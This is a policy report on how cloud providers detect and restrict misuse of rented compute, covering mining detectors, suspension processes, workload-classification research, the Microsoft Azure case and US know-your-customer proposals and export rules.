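Sign-up checks depend on a customer's identity, which is the easiest thing for the customer to fake. Billing records are much more reliable, and a provider can use them to calculate the most computing a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. For example, 800 H100s running for 30 days at a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁵ operations on those machines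 without knowing anything about the customer's work.

Heim and colleagues recommend also tracking how many operations per second each customer has available, because a customer can split training among several providers. A very fast cluster can deserve attention even if the customer rents it only briefly.

### How mining detectors work

Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out small pieces of work and shares the rewards. Their machines have to keep contacting the pool, and a provider can see those contacts without reading what the machines send. Amazon GuardDuty, a security service that AWS customers can turn on, checks network records for addresses and domain names linked to cryptocurrency. According to AWS, it also analyses commands in the customer's account, such as requests to start machines. Customers can also let it install a small program that observes what runs on each machine.

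Contact with one of these addresses doesn't prove that a machine is mining. According to AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*, legitimate blockchain work triggers the same alerts, so AWS suggests that customers doing this work silence the alerts for the machines involved.

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection examines a virtual machine's memory. It runs in the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into several virtual machines, so customers don't have to install anything or give up processor time. According to Google Cloud, the service scans a machine immediately after its creation and every 30 minutes after that. It compares programs in memory with fingerprints of known mining software and searches for patterns typical of mining, such as fixed numbers used in the calculations. Even if the mining runs on a GPU, the program directing it is normally in ordinary memory,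 where the scanner should be able to find it.

Google says that automated systems process the memory and analyse only what they need to detect threats. Still, the service shows that a provider can technically inspect what a customer is running, at least on ordinary virtual machines. Contracts and the likely reaction of customers are the main things stopping providers from doing this for other purposes. The scanner also cannot read Google's Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory, or machines with Arm processors, and it covers Windows mining software poorly.

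Google sells the scanner as part of its higher security tiers, according to Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*. Someone who opens an account to mine cryptocurrency is unlikely to pay for the scanner, so it mainly protects honest customers from intruders. Google also runs its own algorithms to find abusive projects. Google Cloud says these are based on which resources most legitimate customers use, the customer's past usage and how malicious projects typically behave.

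Cryptocurrency mining was a sensible first target for detectors. *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, Google Cloud's 2022 announcement of the scanner, reported that intruders had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of compromised cloud machines. The share may be lower now that intruders can also resell access to AI models.

Google and AWS both make enforcement easier by banning cryptocurrency mining without written approval. Google exempts blockchain work that needs little computing, and AWS doesn't allow mining with free credits at all. Once a provider confirms that an account is being used for unapproved mining, it can stop the machines without first finding out whether the customer or an intruder broke the rules.

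### Google's process from warning to deletion

When Google's algorithms flag a project, the company normally emails its owner to explain the problem and how to fix it. The owner must fix the problem and then appeal, even if Google has only issued a warning. If the owner doesn't respond in time, Google may suspend the project. Google can also suspend a project without warning if the violation creates a security emergency, according to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*.

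| Stage | What happens | Stated time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The owner must fix the problem and appeal | Given in Google's email |
| Emergency | Google suspends the project at once | No notice |
| Appeal | A member of staff reviews the owner's explanation | Two business days "in most cases" |
| Suspension | Workloads stop and users lose access | Google marks the project for deletion after nine months |
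| Deletion | Google erases the project | About 30 days after marking it; some stored data goes much sooner |

The limits for suspension and deletion come from Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Google can also suspend a billing account for missed payments or suspected fraud, which stops every project the account pays for. The owner may then have to submit documents, enter a verification code or make a payment.

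Google Cloud says an appeal should explain what caused the problem, what the owner did about it, whether the activity was intentional and whether someone had broken into the project. Google says a mining alert usually follows a break-in, such as one using a leaked key. Many recipients are therefore victims, and they may first learn of the intrusion from the alert.

Google's terms, as a customer quotes them in *Suspended for allegedly sending queries to websites to artificially increase traffic*, allow immediate suspension when the company suspects unauthorised access. Google promises to lift the suspension once the cause is gone. It also promises to give its reason as soon as reasonably possible if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it.

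### Customers who say Google was wrong

Google says that its algorithms mistake a customer's intentional activity for abuse only in "extremely rare instances", but it doesn't publish a number. Most of the public evidence comes from posts by customers, who give only their own side.

The clearest case comes from *Project repeatedly suspended* (Harrison, 2019), which describes a long series of hobby computations run on Google's machines. Google suspended the project for suspected mining, reinstated it two days after an appeal and suspended it again a week later. This happened four times. At that rate, the project was down for about two days in every nine. Harrison checked for a break-in each time and found none. The four reinstatements support this account, although they aren't an admission of error. The successful appeals apparently didn't stop Google's algorithms from flagging the same work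 again.

A long, steady calculation can resemble mining if a detector relies heavily on processor use. Another customer, davedw, reported that Google stopped a free machine for potential mining and then did not answer questions about how to avoid another shutdown. Someone replied on the forum that reviews take three to five business days, longer than the two given in Google's FAQ.

Suspension can also make it harder to write a good appeal. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the operator of PoolParty, a web app for live entertainment, denied any mining. Google wanted to know what had caused the problem, but the operator could no longer open the logs, which were the best evidence and might have revealed an intruder.

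Some suspensions are justified at first but last too long. In *Project suspended for 14+ days due to “abusive activity consistent with hijacking”*, a customer accepts that someone had probably copied a key for Google's AI models. The customer deleted the key and found no unexpected charges in the still accessible part of the account, but the project remained suspended for more than two weeks. In *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a business reports that Google shut down its live service without warning and did not say which credentials were involved. Both customers may have had intruders, so these posts are better evidence of slow or unclear handling than of false alarms.

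Google could reduce the harm without weakening its detectors by giving suspended owners read-only access to their logs, and by stopping only the suspicious machine when the rest of the project looks normal. Stopping only one machine would be riskier if an intruder had the owner's password, because the intruder could start another.

### How much someone can take before the shutdown

A simple formula gives the most GPU time that an abuser can take from one account:

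GPU-hours lost = GPUs allowed × hours until shutdown

Suppose a fraudster opens a new account with a limit of 8 GPUs, while an intruder hijacks an established account with a limit of 800. If the provider stops both after six hours, the fraudster has taken at most 48 GPU-hours and the intruder at most 4,800.

| Time until shutdown | New account with 8 GPUs | Hijacked account with 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
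| 30 minutes | 4 GPU-hours | 400 GPU-hours |
| 6 hours | 48 GPU-hours | 4,800 GPU-hours |
| 2 days | 384 GPU-hours | 38,400 GPU-hours |
| 14 days | 2,688 GPU-hours | 268,800 GPU-hours |

At AWS's list price for B200s, the six-hour losses come to about $680 and $68,000. Actual losses may be lower, because the provider may not have 800 GPUs free and the intruder may not use them all. The formula applies to each account separately, so a fraudster with 100 new accounts could take as much as the intruder.

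To limit the intruder to 48 GPU-hours, the provider would have to stop the machines within 3.6 minutes. Google's scanner checks running machines only every 30 minutes, so mining that began just after a scan could use 400 GPU-hours before the next one. For accounts this large, even very good detection can't fully make up for a high quota.

The time until shutdown also includes how long someone takes to act. If a detector finds the mining after 30 minutes but the customer doesn't read the alert for another five and a half hours, the total is six hours. Cutting the detection time to one minute would reduce the loss by only 8%. Automatic suspension would save far more, but it would also shut down people like Harrison before anyone had heard their explanation. A provider could reasonably suspend immediately when hundreds of GPUs suddenly start in an unusual region, but warn the customer first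 when one small machine looks suspicious.

A six-hour limit hurts miners more than it hurts some AI developers. A miner earns money by the hour and loses all later income when the machines stop. But someone fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, may have finished by then. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 48 GPU-hours on H100s provide about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.4 billion tokens, far more text than many fine-tuning jobs use. The person can then copy the model elsewhere, and closing the account won't get it back.

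Larger training runs are easier to interrupt. After six hours with 800 H100s, the intruder would have completed only 7% of a run of 10²³ operations. The provider would still have to notice the intrusion, and mining detectors would be little help.

### Why illicit training looks like ordinary business

A company that trains a model normally uses the same widely available software as everyone else, and its machines don't need to contact a mining pool or any other suspicious address. They may run at full power for weeks, but customers rent GPUs to do that. Providers also have no general ban on training, so training alone isn't a violation.

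Detectors may still catch an intruder who trains a model, because the break-in itself can look unusual. For example, 72 GPUs might suddenly start in a region the design firm's staff have never used. A restricted customer using its own account gives the provider no such clue. If the provider never shuts down that customer's workload, the formula sets no useful limit.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers should help governments oversee the largest AI projects in four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store basic information about customers and their compute use. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and whether their activity matches what they declared. As enforcers, they would restrict customers who break the rules. Providers already do much of the security and record keeping for commercial reasons, but checking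 what customers use compute for would be a much bigger change.

The main technical tool proposed for detecting abusive workloads is workload classification, which uses measurements taken from outside the job to work out whether a customer is training a model, using a finished one (inference) or doing something else, such as a scientific calculation. The provider would start with customers whose clusters are large enough to train a leading model, so it could ignore nearly everyone else. It would verify each customer's identity, ask what the cluster was for and compare the answer with the measurements. If the two didn't match, or the classification was uncertain, a person would investigate.

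Large training runs should be fairly easy to recognize. They have light internet traffic, and Heim and colleagues also expected them to use tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant rate, with distinctive patterns of traffic between machines. They were less sure that the classifiers available in 2024 would work in production. One had reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs, but researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few types of machine. Real customers are more varied, and Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

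### Tests of workload classification in 2026

Researchers have since tested classifiers against people who try to hide training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine basic readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

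The method works partly because training needs more calculation than inference for the same amount of text. Training involves processing the text and then working out how to adjust each of the model's parameters, and this second step takes about twice as much calculation as the first. A user can spread out or reduce this extra work, but can't train the model without it.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that ran across several GPUs, even when the disguise was new to it. It caught only 43% to 87% of single-GPU jobs whose disguises were designed by someone who had studied the classifier. The method therefore looks more promising for detecting large training runs, which need many GPUs, than small fine-tuning jobs.

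The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer can't tamper with the provider's underlying software or hardware. That is reasonable for many virtual machines, but customers who rent a whole physical server may control more of the software that reports the readings.

Measuring electricity from outside the GPU avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training (including fine-tuning), inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Updates to a model's parameters were especially recognisable because the GPU briefly draws much less power during them.

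Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, although it had not been trained on them. It detected disguised fine-tuning that changed only a small part of the model 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule for brief power drops raised this to at least 98%. The experiment used a single GPU, and the method requires someone to install and protect a probe. A cloud provider could do that in its own data centre but would have to equip a very large number of machines.

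Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught software only what permitted work looks like and had it flag anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds.

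But the result depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If the customer secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the software can learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of trouble. Kimpson also tested only a small model, with 168 million parameters.

False alarms could be a serious problem at the scale of a cloud provider. Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. If the same rate held across 10,000 GPUs, and the provider monitored each GPU separately, it would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. It could reduce that number by combining readings from GPUs working on the same job. At Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% error rate, a provider would falsely accuse about 31 of every 1,000 customers who truthfully said they weren't training anything, though it could make the classifier less sensitive.

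None of these tests involved distinguishing lawful from unlawful training, and the readings alone probably aren't enough to do so. A classifier that detected training perfectly would flag both the X-ray start-up and a front company for a restricted customer. It would be most useful when a customer had promised to run only inference, or when a law required developers to report large training runs. In other cases, the provider would still need to know who the customer was and what the model was for. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could eventually use confidential computing, which prevents Google's scanner from inspecting encrypted machines, to prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest.

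### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense, a customer whose identity was never in doubt. The case began with questions about how the ministry used Azure during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) reported that May that it had found no evidence the ministry had broken its terms of service, after interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm.

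On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days later, the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

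Smith said Microsoft had never looked at the ministry's content. The reviewers used the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between staff. Smith also thanked *The Guardian* because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's earlier review had also examined documents, so access to records was not enough by itself. The newspaper's specific allegations probably helped the second review find what the first had missed. The evidence was still indirect. Microsoft established that the ministry used certain services and that this fitted parts of the reporting, but according to The Decoder, it never examined the contents of the military data, including the recordings.

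Microsoft's decision came 50 days after the article, whereas an automated system can stop a mining machine within minutes. Some of that delay was reasonable because Microsoft was dealing with a government customer and a serious accusation, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. A detector can recognize mining from a pattern of use, but storage and processor data could not show whether the people in a recording had been under lawful surveillance.

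The delay may also have made the shutdown less effective because, if the *Guardian*'s reporting is right, most of the data had gone before Microsoft disabled the services. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer it to AWS, according to the reporting, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quoted. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

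The case shows how hard it is for a provider to discover a forbidden purpose when the customer pays, uses its real name and runs nothing that looks technically unusual. A restricted company training a model would present the same difficulty, and might also hide its name. The case doesn't fit the definition of restricted compute, though, because Microsoft was enforcing its own terms, not a law excluding the customer. It also concerned storage and AI services more than rented GPUs.

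Microsoft's later changes rely mostly on people. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company is strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts and will periodically review how its policies apply as circumstances change. It has also given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. An employee who works with a customer may know what a project is for, which power readings can't reveal. But this will help least with self-service customers, who may rent GPUs for months without speaking to anyone at the company.

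## Proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers

The US government has been trying since January 2021 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but nearly six years later it has no general requirement in force. The effort began as a measure against hackers, and AI became part of it only in 2023. This helps explain why the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 is rather poorly suited to controlling access to restricted compute.

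### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and threaten critical infrastructure, then quickly moving to new ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice that later proposed such rules. Some hackers rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were, which could leave investigators unable to identify them.

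Commerce asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21. Commenters said that providers had no standard set of sign-up questions, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, called for providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check identities too. Commerce combined the requirements of both orders in one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024.

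Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still have completed the identity-check rule.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) appears not to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. US providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in spring 2026, and that June two members of Congress were promoting a bill on the same subject, which they would have had little reason to do if the rule had been in force.

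### What the rule would have required

Every US provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. Before opening an account, even for a free trial, it would have had to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the US.

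Suppose the X-ray start-up is an American company and its four founders own a quarter each. If all four live in the US, the rule only requires the provider to confirm this. If one is a Canadian living in Toronto, the provider must also collect and verify that founder's details, including a name, an address and a source of payment. It must record the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times, and keep its records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used.

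The provider could verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods or both. If it couldn't form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, it would follow its own written procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account. The maximum civil fine for a violation would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the $22 million contract for 1,000 GPUs described earlier, that would be $44 million.

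But the rule mostly had providers identify foreign customers, not exclude them. Shenzhen University could have given its real name, passed every check and gone on using A100s. The provider would have had a record that investigators could request, which helps them trace a hacker but doesn't stop a customer who is willing to be identified from using the chips.

Commerce could have excluded customers only by imposing what the rule called a special measure. The measure could have banned or restricted accounts for particular foreign persons, or for people in a particular country, if Commerce found reasonable grounds to connect them with malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and the measure would have expired after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Without an extension, it might have bound providers for only about six months, and a hacker could have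 changed servers many times before they had to comply.

The proposed rule would have done more about resale than CoreWeave's terms, which leave much of the checking of final users to its resellers. It would have made the provider responsible for ensuring that each foreign reseller had an adequate identification programme. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Secret resale would still have been hard to stop, because a provider can't demand a programme from a reseller it believes is an ordinary customer.

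A provider would have had 15 days to file a report after learning that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of computing operations, and give the dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. The duty could apply before training began. In one of the rule's examples, a US company provides part of its investment in a foreign developer as cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model.

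Commerce's proposal did not specify the technical conditions that would make a model reportable. The department planned to publish them later, so providers couldn't tell how many customers the reporting duty would cover.

### An exemption for good abuse prevention

A provider could have avoided the identity checks by setting up an approved abuse-deterrence programme. The programme would have needed ways to identify and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims of identity theft. The rule's suggested responses were watching the account, contacting the customer, accepting only trusted payment methods, or refusing or closing the account.

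Providers already do most of what the exemption would have required. To apply, a hyperscaler could have documented the fraud screening, detection systems and suspension procedures it had built to protect revenue, and added staff training, oversight of resellers and approval by a senior manager. Before deciding, the Commerce Department would have consulted defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials, and considered whether the provider helped law enforcement and shared information about abuse with other companies.

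Many of those who commented in 2021 had wanted an exemption like this, to avoid the cost of identity checks. Others thought it would defeat the purpose of the order. The second group was largely right about restricted compute, because the programme required for the exemption only had to address malicious cyber activity, defined as attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers and data. A front company that only trains a model does none of these things, so a provider could have run an excellent programme without learning who owned that customer.

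The exemption did not cover the training reports, which had to name the customer's ultimate owner. An exempt provider would therefore still have needed ownership information about any foreign customer it knew to be training a large enough model. It would have used automated abuse detection for most customers and questioned a few very large ones more closely.

### The case for checking the largest customers

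In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim argued for concentrating know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the largest customers, whether foreign or American. They thought a complete ban on Chinese cloud access would cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own supply. With KYC, the government could see who was training the most powerful models, restrict particular customers, and enforce any future safety rules for American developers.

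One proposal would set the initial threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers would track each customer's total from billing records, flag customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the required checks.

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. The table applies the threshold to three rentals, using the speed per H100 assumed in earlier sections.

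| Rental | Operations | Share of threshold | What the provider would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for three days | 1.0 × 10²³ | 0.5% | Nothing |
| 1,000 H100s for a year | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 63% | Flag the customer after about 289 days |
| 5,000 H100s for a year | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 315% | Finish the checks by day 116, and preferably before signing |

The result depends on whether the provider uses the chips' rated speed or their useful speed. At the rated speed, the year-long rental of 1,000 GPUs would come to 158% of the threshold. A law would need to specify which speed to use.

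Egan and Heim suggested that checks above the threshold be much closer to a bank's than to a payment card check. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and government identification numbers, then compare them with official registers. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether anyone was subletting it. If the customer was on a US restricted list, had strong links to a country of concern or couldn't explain its funding, the provider would report the customer to the government.

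Checking who is paying for large GPU orders would probably have caught more restricted compute than the proposed rule's basic identity check. A front company with a Singapore address can prove that it exists, but it may have more trouble explaining who is paying for 5,000 GPUs. The costs would also be easier to bear, because customers of this size already negotiate with salespeople and have already prepared most of the documents for their banks.

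Egan and Heim acknowledged that their scheme would miss small, specialised models with dangerous uses. They also expected some customers to split their work among several cloud companies, much as some people made several smaller transactions after US banks had to report those above $10,000. Splitting one large training run is harder than splitting cash because the machines need fast connections, but a developer could easily move its smaller experiments elsewhere. Providers would have to share information to notice this, which might raise problems under competition law.

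The threshold would also cover more models now than in 2023, when it would have covered only a handful. A run of that size takes about 14 million H100-hours, or $35 million at the illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, which many more companies can now afford. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Raising it would keep the burden low, but it would also let a larger number of restricted customers train models as large as GPT-4 without a check.

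Without enforcement, the US Bank Secrecy Act had little effect on banks' reporting for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. A cloud company has an even clearer reason than a bank to be lax with a large customer, who may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

### How much the checks would cost

Business groups strongly opposed the proposed rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, wanted the Commerce Department to withdraw it. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted the department to drop or greatly narrow the identity checks.

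The Commerce Department estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each know-your-customer review. The comparison is probably unfair for small customers, because a bank often has to investigate a company's business and the source of its money. The proposed rule required less and let providers adjust their methods to the risk.

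Even so, the true cost matters a lot for small accounts. If an honest customer is worth $500 in profit, as in the earlier fraud example, a $39 check takes 8% of that and a $500 review takes all of it. The customer with the Korean speech model expected to spend as little as $35 a month. For a $22 million GPU contract, even a $4,500 review would add only 0.02% to the price. Cost is therefore a strong objection to checking every customer, but a very weak one to checking the largest.

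The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that providers would have to check Americans, because they can't know which customers are foreign without asking. The proposal's text supports this, since it required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. The detailed record-keeping applied only to foreign customers and owners, but a cautious provider facing large fines might well have kept proof for everyone.

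The same group warned that the rule could cover blogs and folders of family photos. That seems exaggerated, because the definition required that customers be able to run software they chose. But the notice also listed services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and these don't obviously fit the definition. Commerce's low estimate was 25 affected providers, while the coalition pointed to an industry category with more than 17,000 companies. The definition clearly covered GPU clouds, but much of the internet industry couldn't be sure whether the rule applied to it.

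### False names and stolen accounts

The objection most relevant to illicit compute is that criminals would lie about who they are. Voci argued that sophisticated attackers would hide their location or use stolen credentials to pass as Americans. Both groups cited a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. According to the coalition, the committee found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The committee consists of industry executives, so its view isn't entirely independent.

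The cases in earlier sections offer a rough test.

| Case | What the rule would have added | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| PurpleUrchin's free accounts | An identity check for each account, if the rule covered these services | Large, since an account earned only about two cents |
| Parks, a Nebraskan using several company names | Reasonable steps to confirm a US person's identity | Some, if the provider compared documents across accounts |
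| Ho, a Singaporean posing as an American executive | The same steps | Some, if the provider asked for documents or contacted the real executive |
| An intruder in the design firm's account | Almost nothing | Very small |
| Shenzhen University | A verified name and a record | A clearer trail, but no refusal |

Voci is right about hijacking. The rule would have required periodic checks that the customer's details were still accurate, but the design firm's details would have stayed accurate throughout the theft. Records of IP addresses might have helped investigators afterwards.

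An identity check can be useful against fraud even if a determined criminal can pass it, because false documents cost money and PurpleUrchin would have needed them for thousands of accounts. Someone hoping to steal millions, as Parks did, could afford much better documents, and the provider would then have to detect the fraud from unpaid bills and unusual usage, as it does now.

A restricted customer may not need to lie, because it can buy computing through a front company that is a real business. The proposed rule required the names of the company's beneficial owners, which would help expose the arrangement if the true owner held at least 25% of the company or clearly controlled it. It would help much less if the company had independent owners and was reselling the computing to the restricted customer.

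Both groups thought abuse prevention would work better than identity checks. They are probably right about cyberattacks and mining, since a provider can stop harmful activity without knowing who is behind it. But this argument doesn't apply to restricted training, because it looks like lawful training.

They also disliked the terms of the exemption offered in return for preventing abuse. The proposal set no deadline for a decision and allowed Commerce to revoke an exemption at any time. Voci asked for a written explanation of any refusal, a right of appeal and a chance to fix problems before losing an exemption. These requests are reasonable and closely resemble what cloud customers ask for when a provider refuses them a GPU or suspends their project.

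### Privacy and the limits on reporting customers

Voci warned that the rule could conflict with foreign privacy laws and drive European customers to non-American providers. European regulators already worried about US officials' access to data held by American cloud companies. The rule required providers to protect the records, by encryption or other means, and to limit sharing them with third parties. These safeguards mainly protected customers from outsiders and curious employees. They did less to address the regulators' concern, since one stated purpose of the records was to help the US government with investigations.

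Voci suggested limiting the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allied countries. This would spare most Europeans, but a Chinese company could avoid the checks by renting through a subsidiary in an allied country. The provider would have to investigate the subsidiary's ownership to detect this.

The training reports may conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US privacy law that generally prohibits cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, the customer's consent or another exception. Voci argued that Commerce hadn't explained how providers could file the reports without breaking this law, and the text of the proposed rule doesn't explain it either.

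The reports were also to include facts that providers might not have, such as how a customer protected its trained model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said providers had no way of knowing when customers were training AI. That was too strong even in 2024, since a customer might state its plans in a contract. The 2026 experiments suggest that providers could also detect much large-scale training from power and GPU readings. Providers would still find it very difficult to recognise which models could help with cyberattacks.

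As an alternative, Voci proposed reporting only customers who used a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁶ operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period such as three months. Providers can measure all three. The time limit is meant to exclude companies that slowly accumulate operations for other purposes, but a restricted developer could also avoid being reported by training for slightly longer. At the speed assumed here, a customer would need about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A customer with 30,000 could do the same amount of training in 96 days and would not be reported.

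### The Cloud Security Act

A cloud provider that suspects a customer of getting around export controls takes a legal risk if it hands over that customer's records. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, announced a bill to remove part of this legal risk. The Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026).

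The sponsors' statement describes voluntary reporting, but it also quotes Moolenaar as saying that the bill would require companies to verify their users. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reported, before the bill had a number, that the text required KYC rules. The introduced bill's official title, as recorded by U.S. Congress, covers only exceptions for notifications to the government about specified foreign entities. Moolenaar and the article were most likely describing an earlier draft.

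The bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9546 on 30 June, four days after it was announced, according to U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026). Introduction is only the first step towards becoming law. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority to regulate remote access to controlled chips, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

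Voluntary reporting would help a provider that was already suspicious. For example, a CoreWeave salesperson might notice during a check-in that a customer's engineers all worked for a different company. Under the bill, CoreWeave could report this to Commerce with less fear of breaking privacy law.

But a provider will have little to report if it never asks who owns its customers, and it may lose a customer by reporting them. Some providers would probably report anyway, to avoid a scandal or a later penalty. The bill would therefore be most useful alongside a duty to check who owns customers, which the introduced version seems to have dropped.

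### California's attempt and the position elsewhere

California came close to requiring checks in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that did not become law. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to collect identity and payment details from any customer who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They would also have had to be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. The bill covered new models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so the start-ups and researchers in earlier sections would have been far below the limit.

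Unlike the federal proposal, SB 1047 treated American and foreign customers alike. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. California's later AI safety law, SB 53, does not require checks on cluster customers.

No jurisdiction appears to enforce know-your-customer (KYC) rules specifically for AI compute as of December 2026. The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on the companies that develop them, not on the cloud providers that rent them GPUs. China has real-name rules for many internet services, but they are not specific to AI computing. The closest equivalent is probably the US remote-access rule of November 2026, because a provider may have to investigate who is using its chips to know whether it needs an export licence.

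## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 targets companies headquartered in China that rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad. These companies pay their bills, and fraud checks tend to accept them. BIS, which administers US export controls, requires a licence to supply chips to the data centres that offer these rentals, rather than banning the rentals directly. This choice explains much of what the rule fails to cover.

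### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners use software on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

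This approach works reasonably well for many goods, because someone who rents a chip can't resell it or build it into a missile. But a company that rents chips to train a model keeps the model when the rental ends. Renting can therefore give an AI developer most of the benefit of buying the chips.

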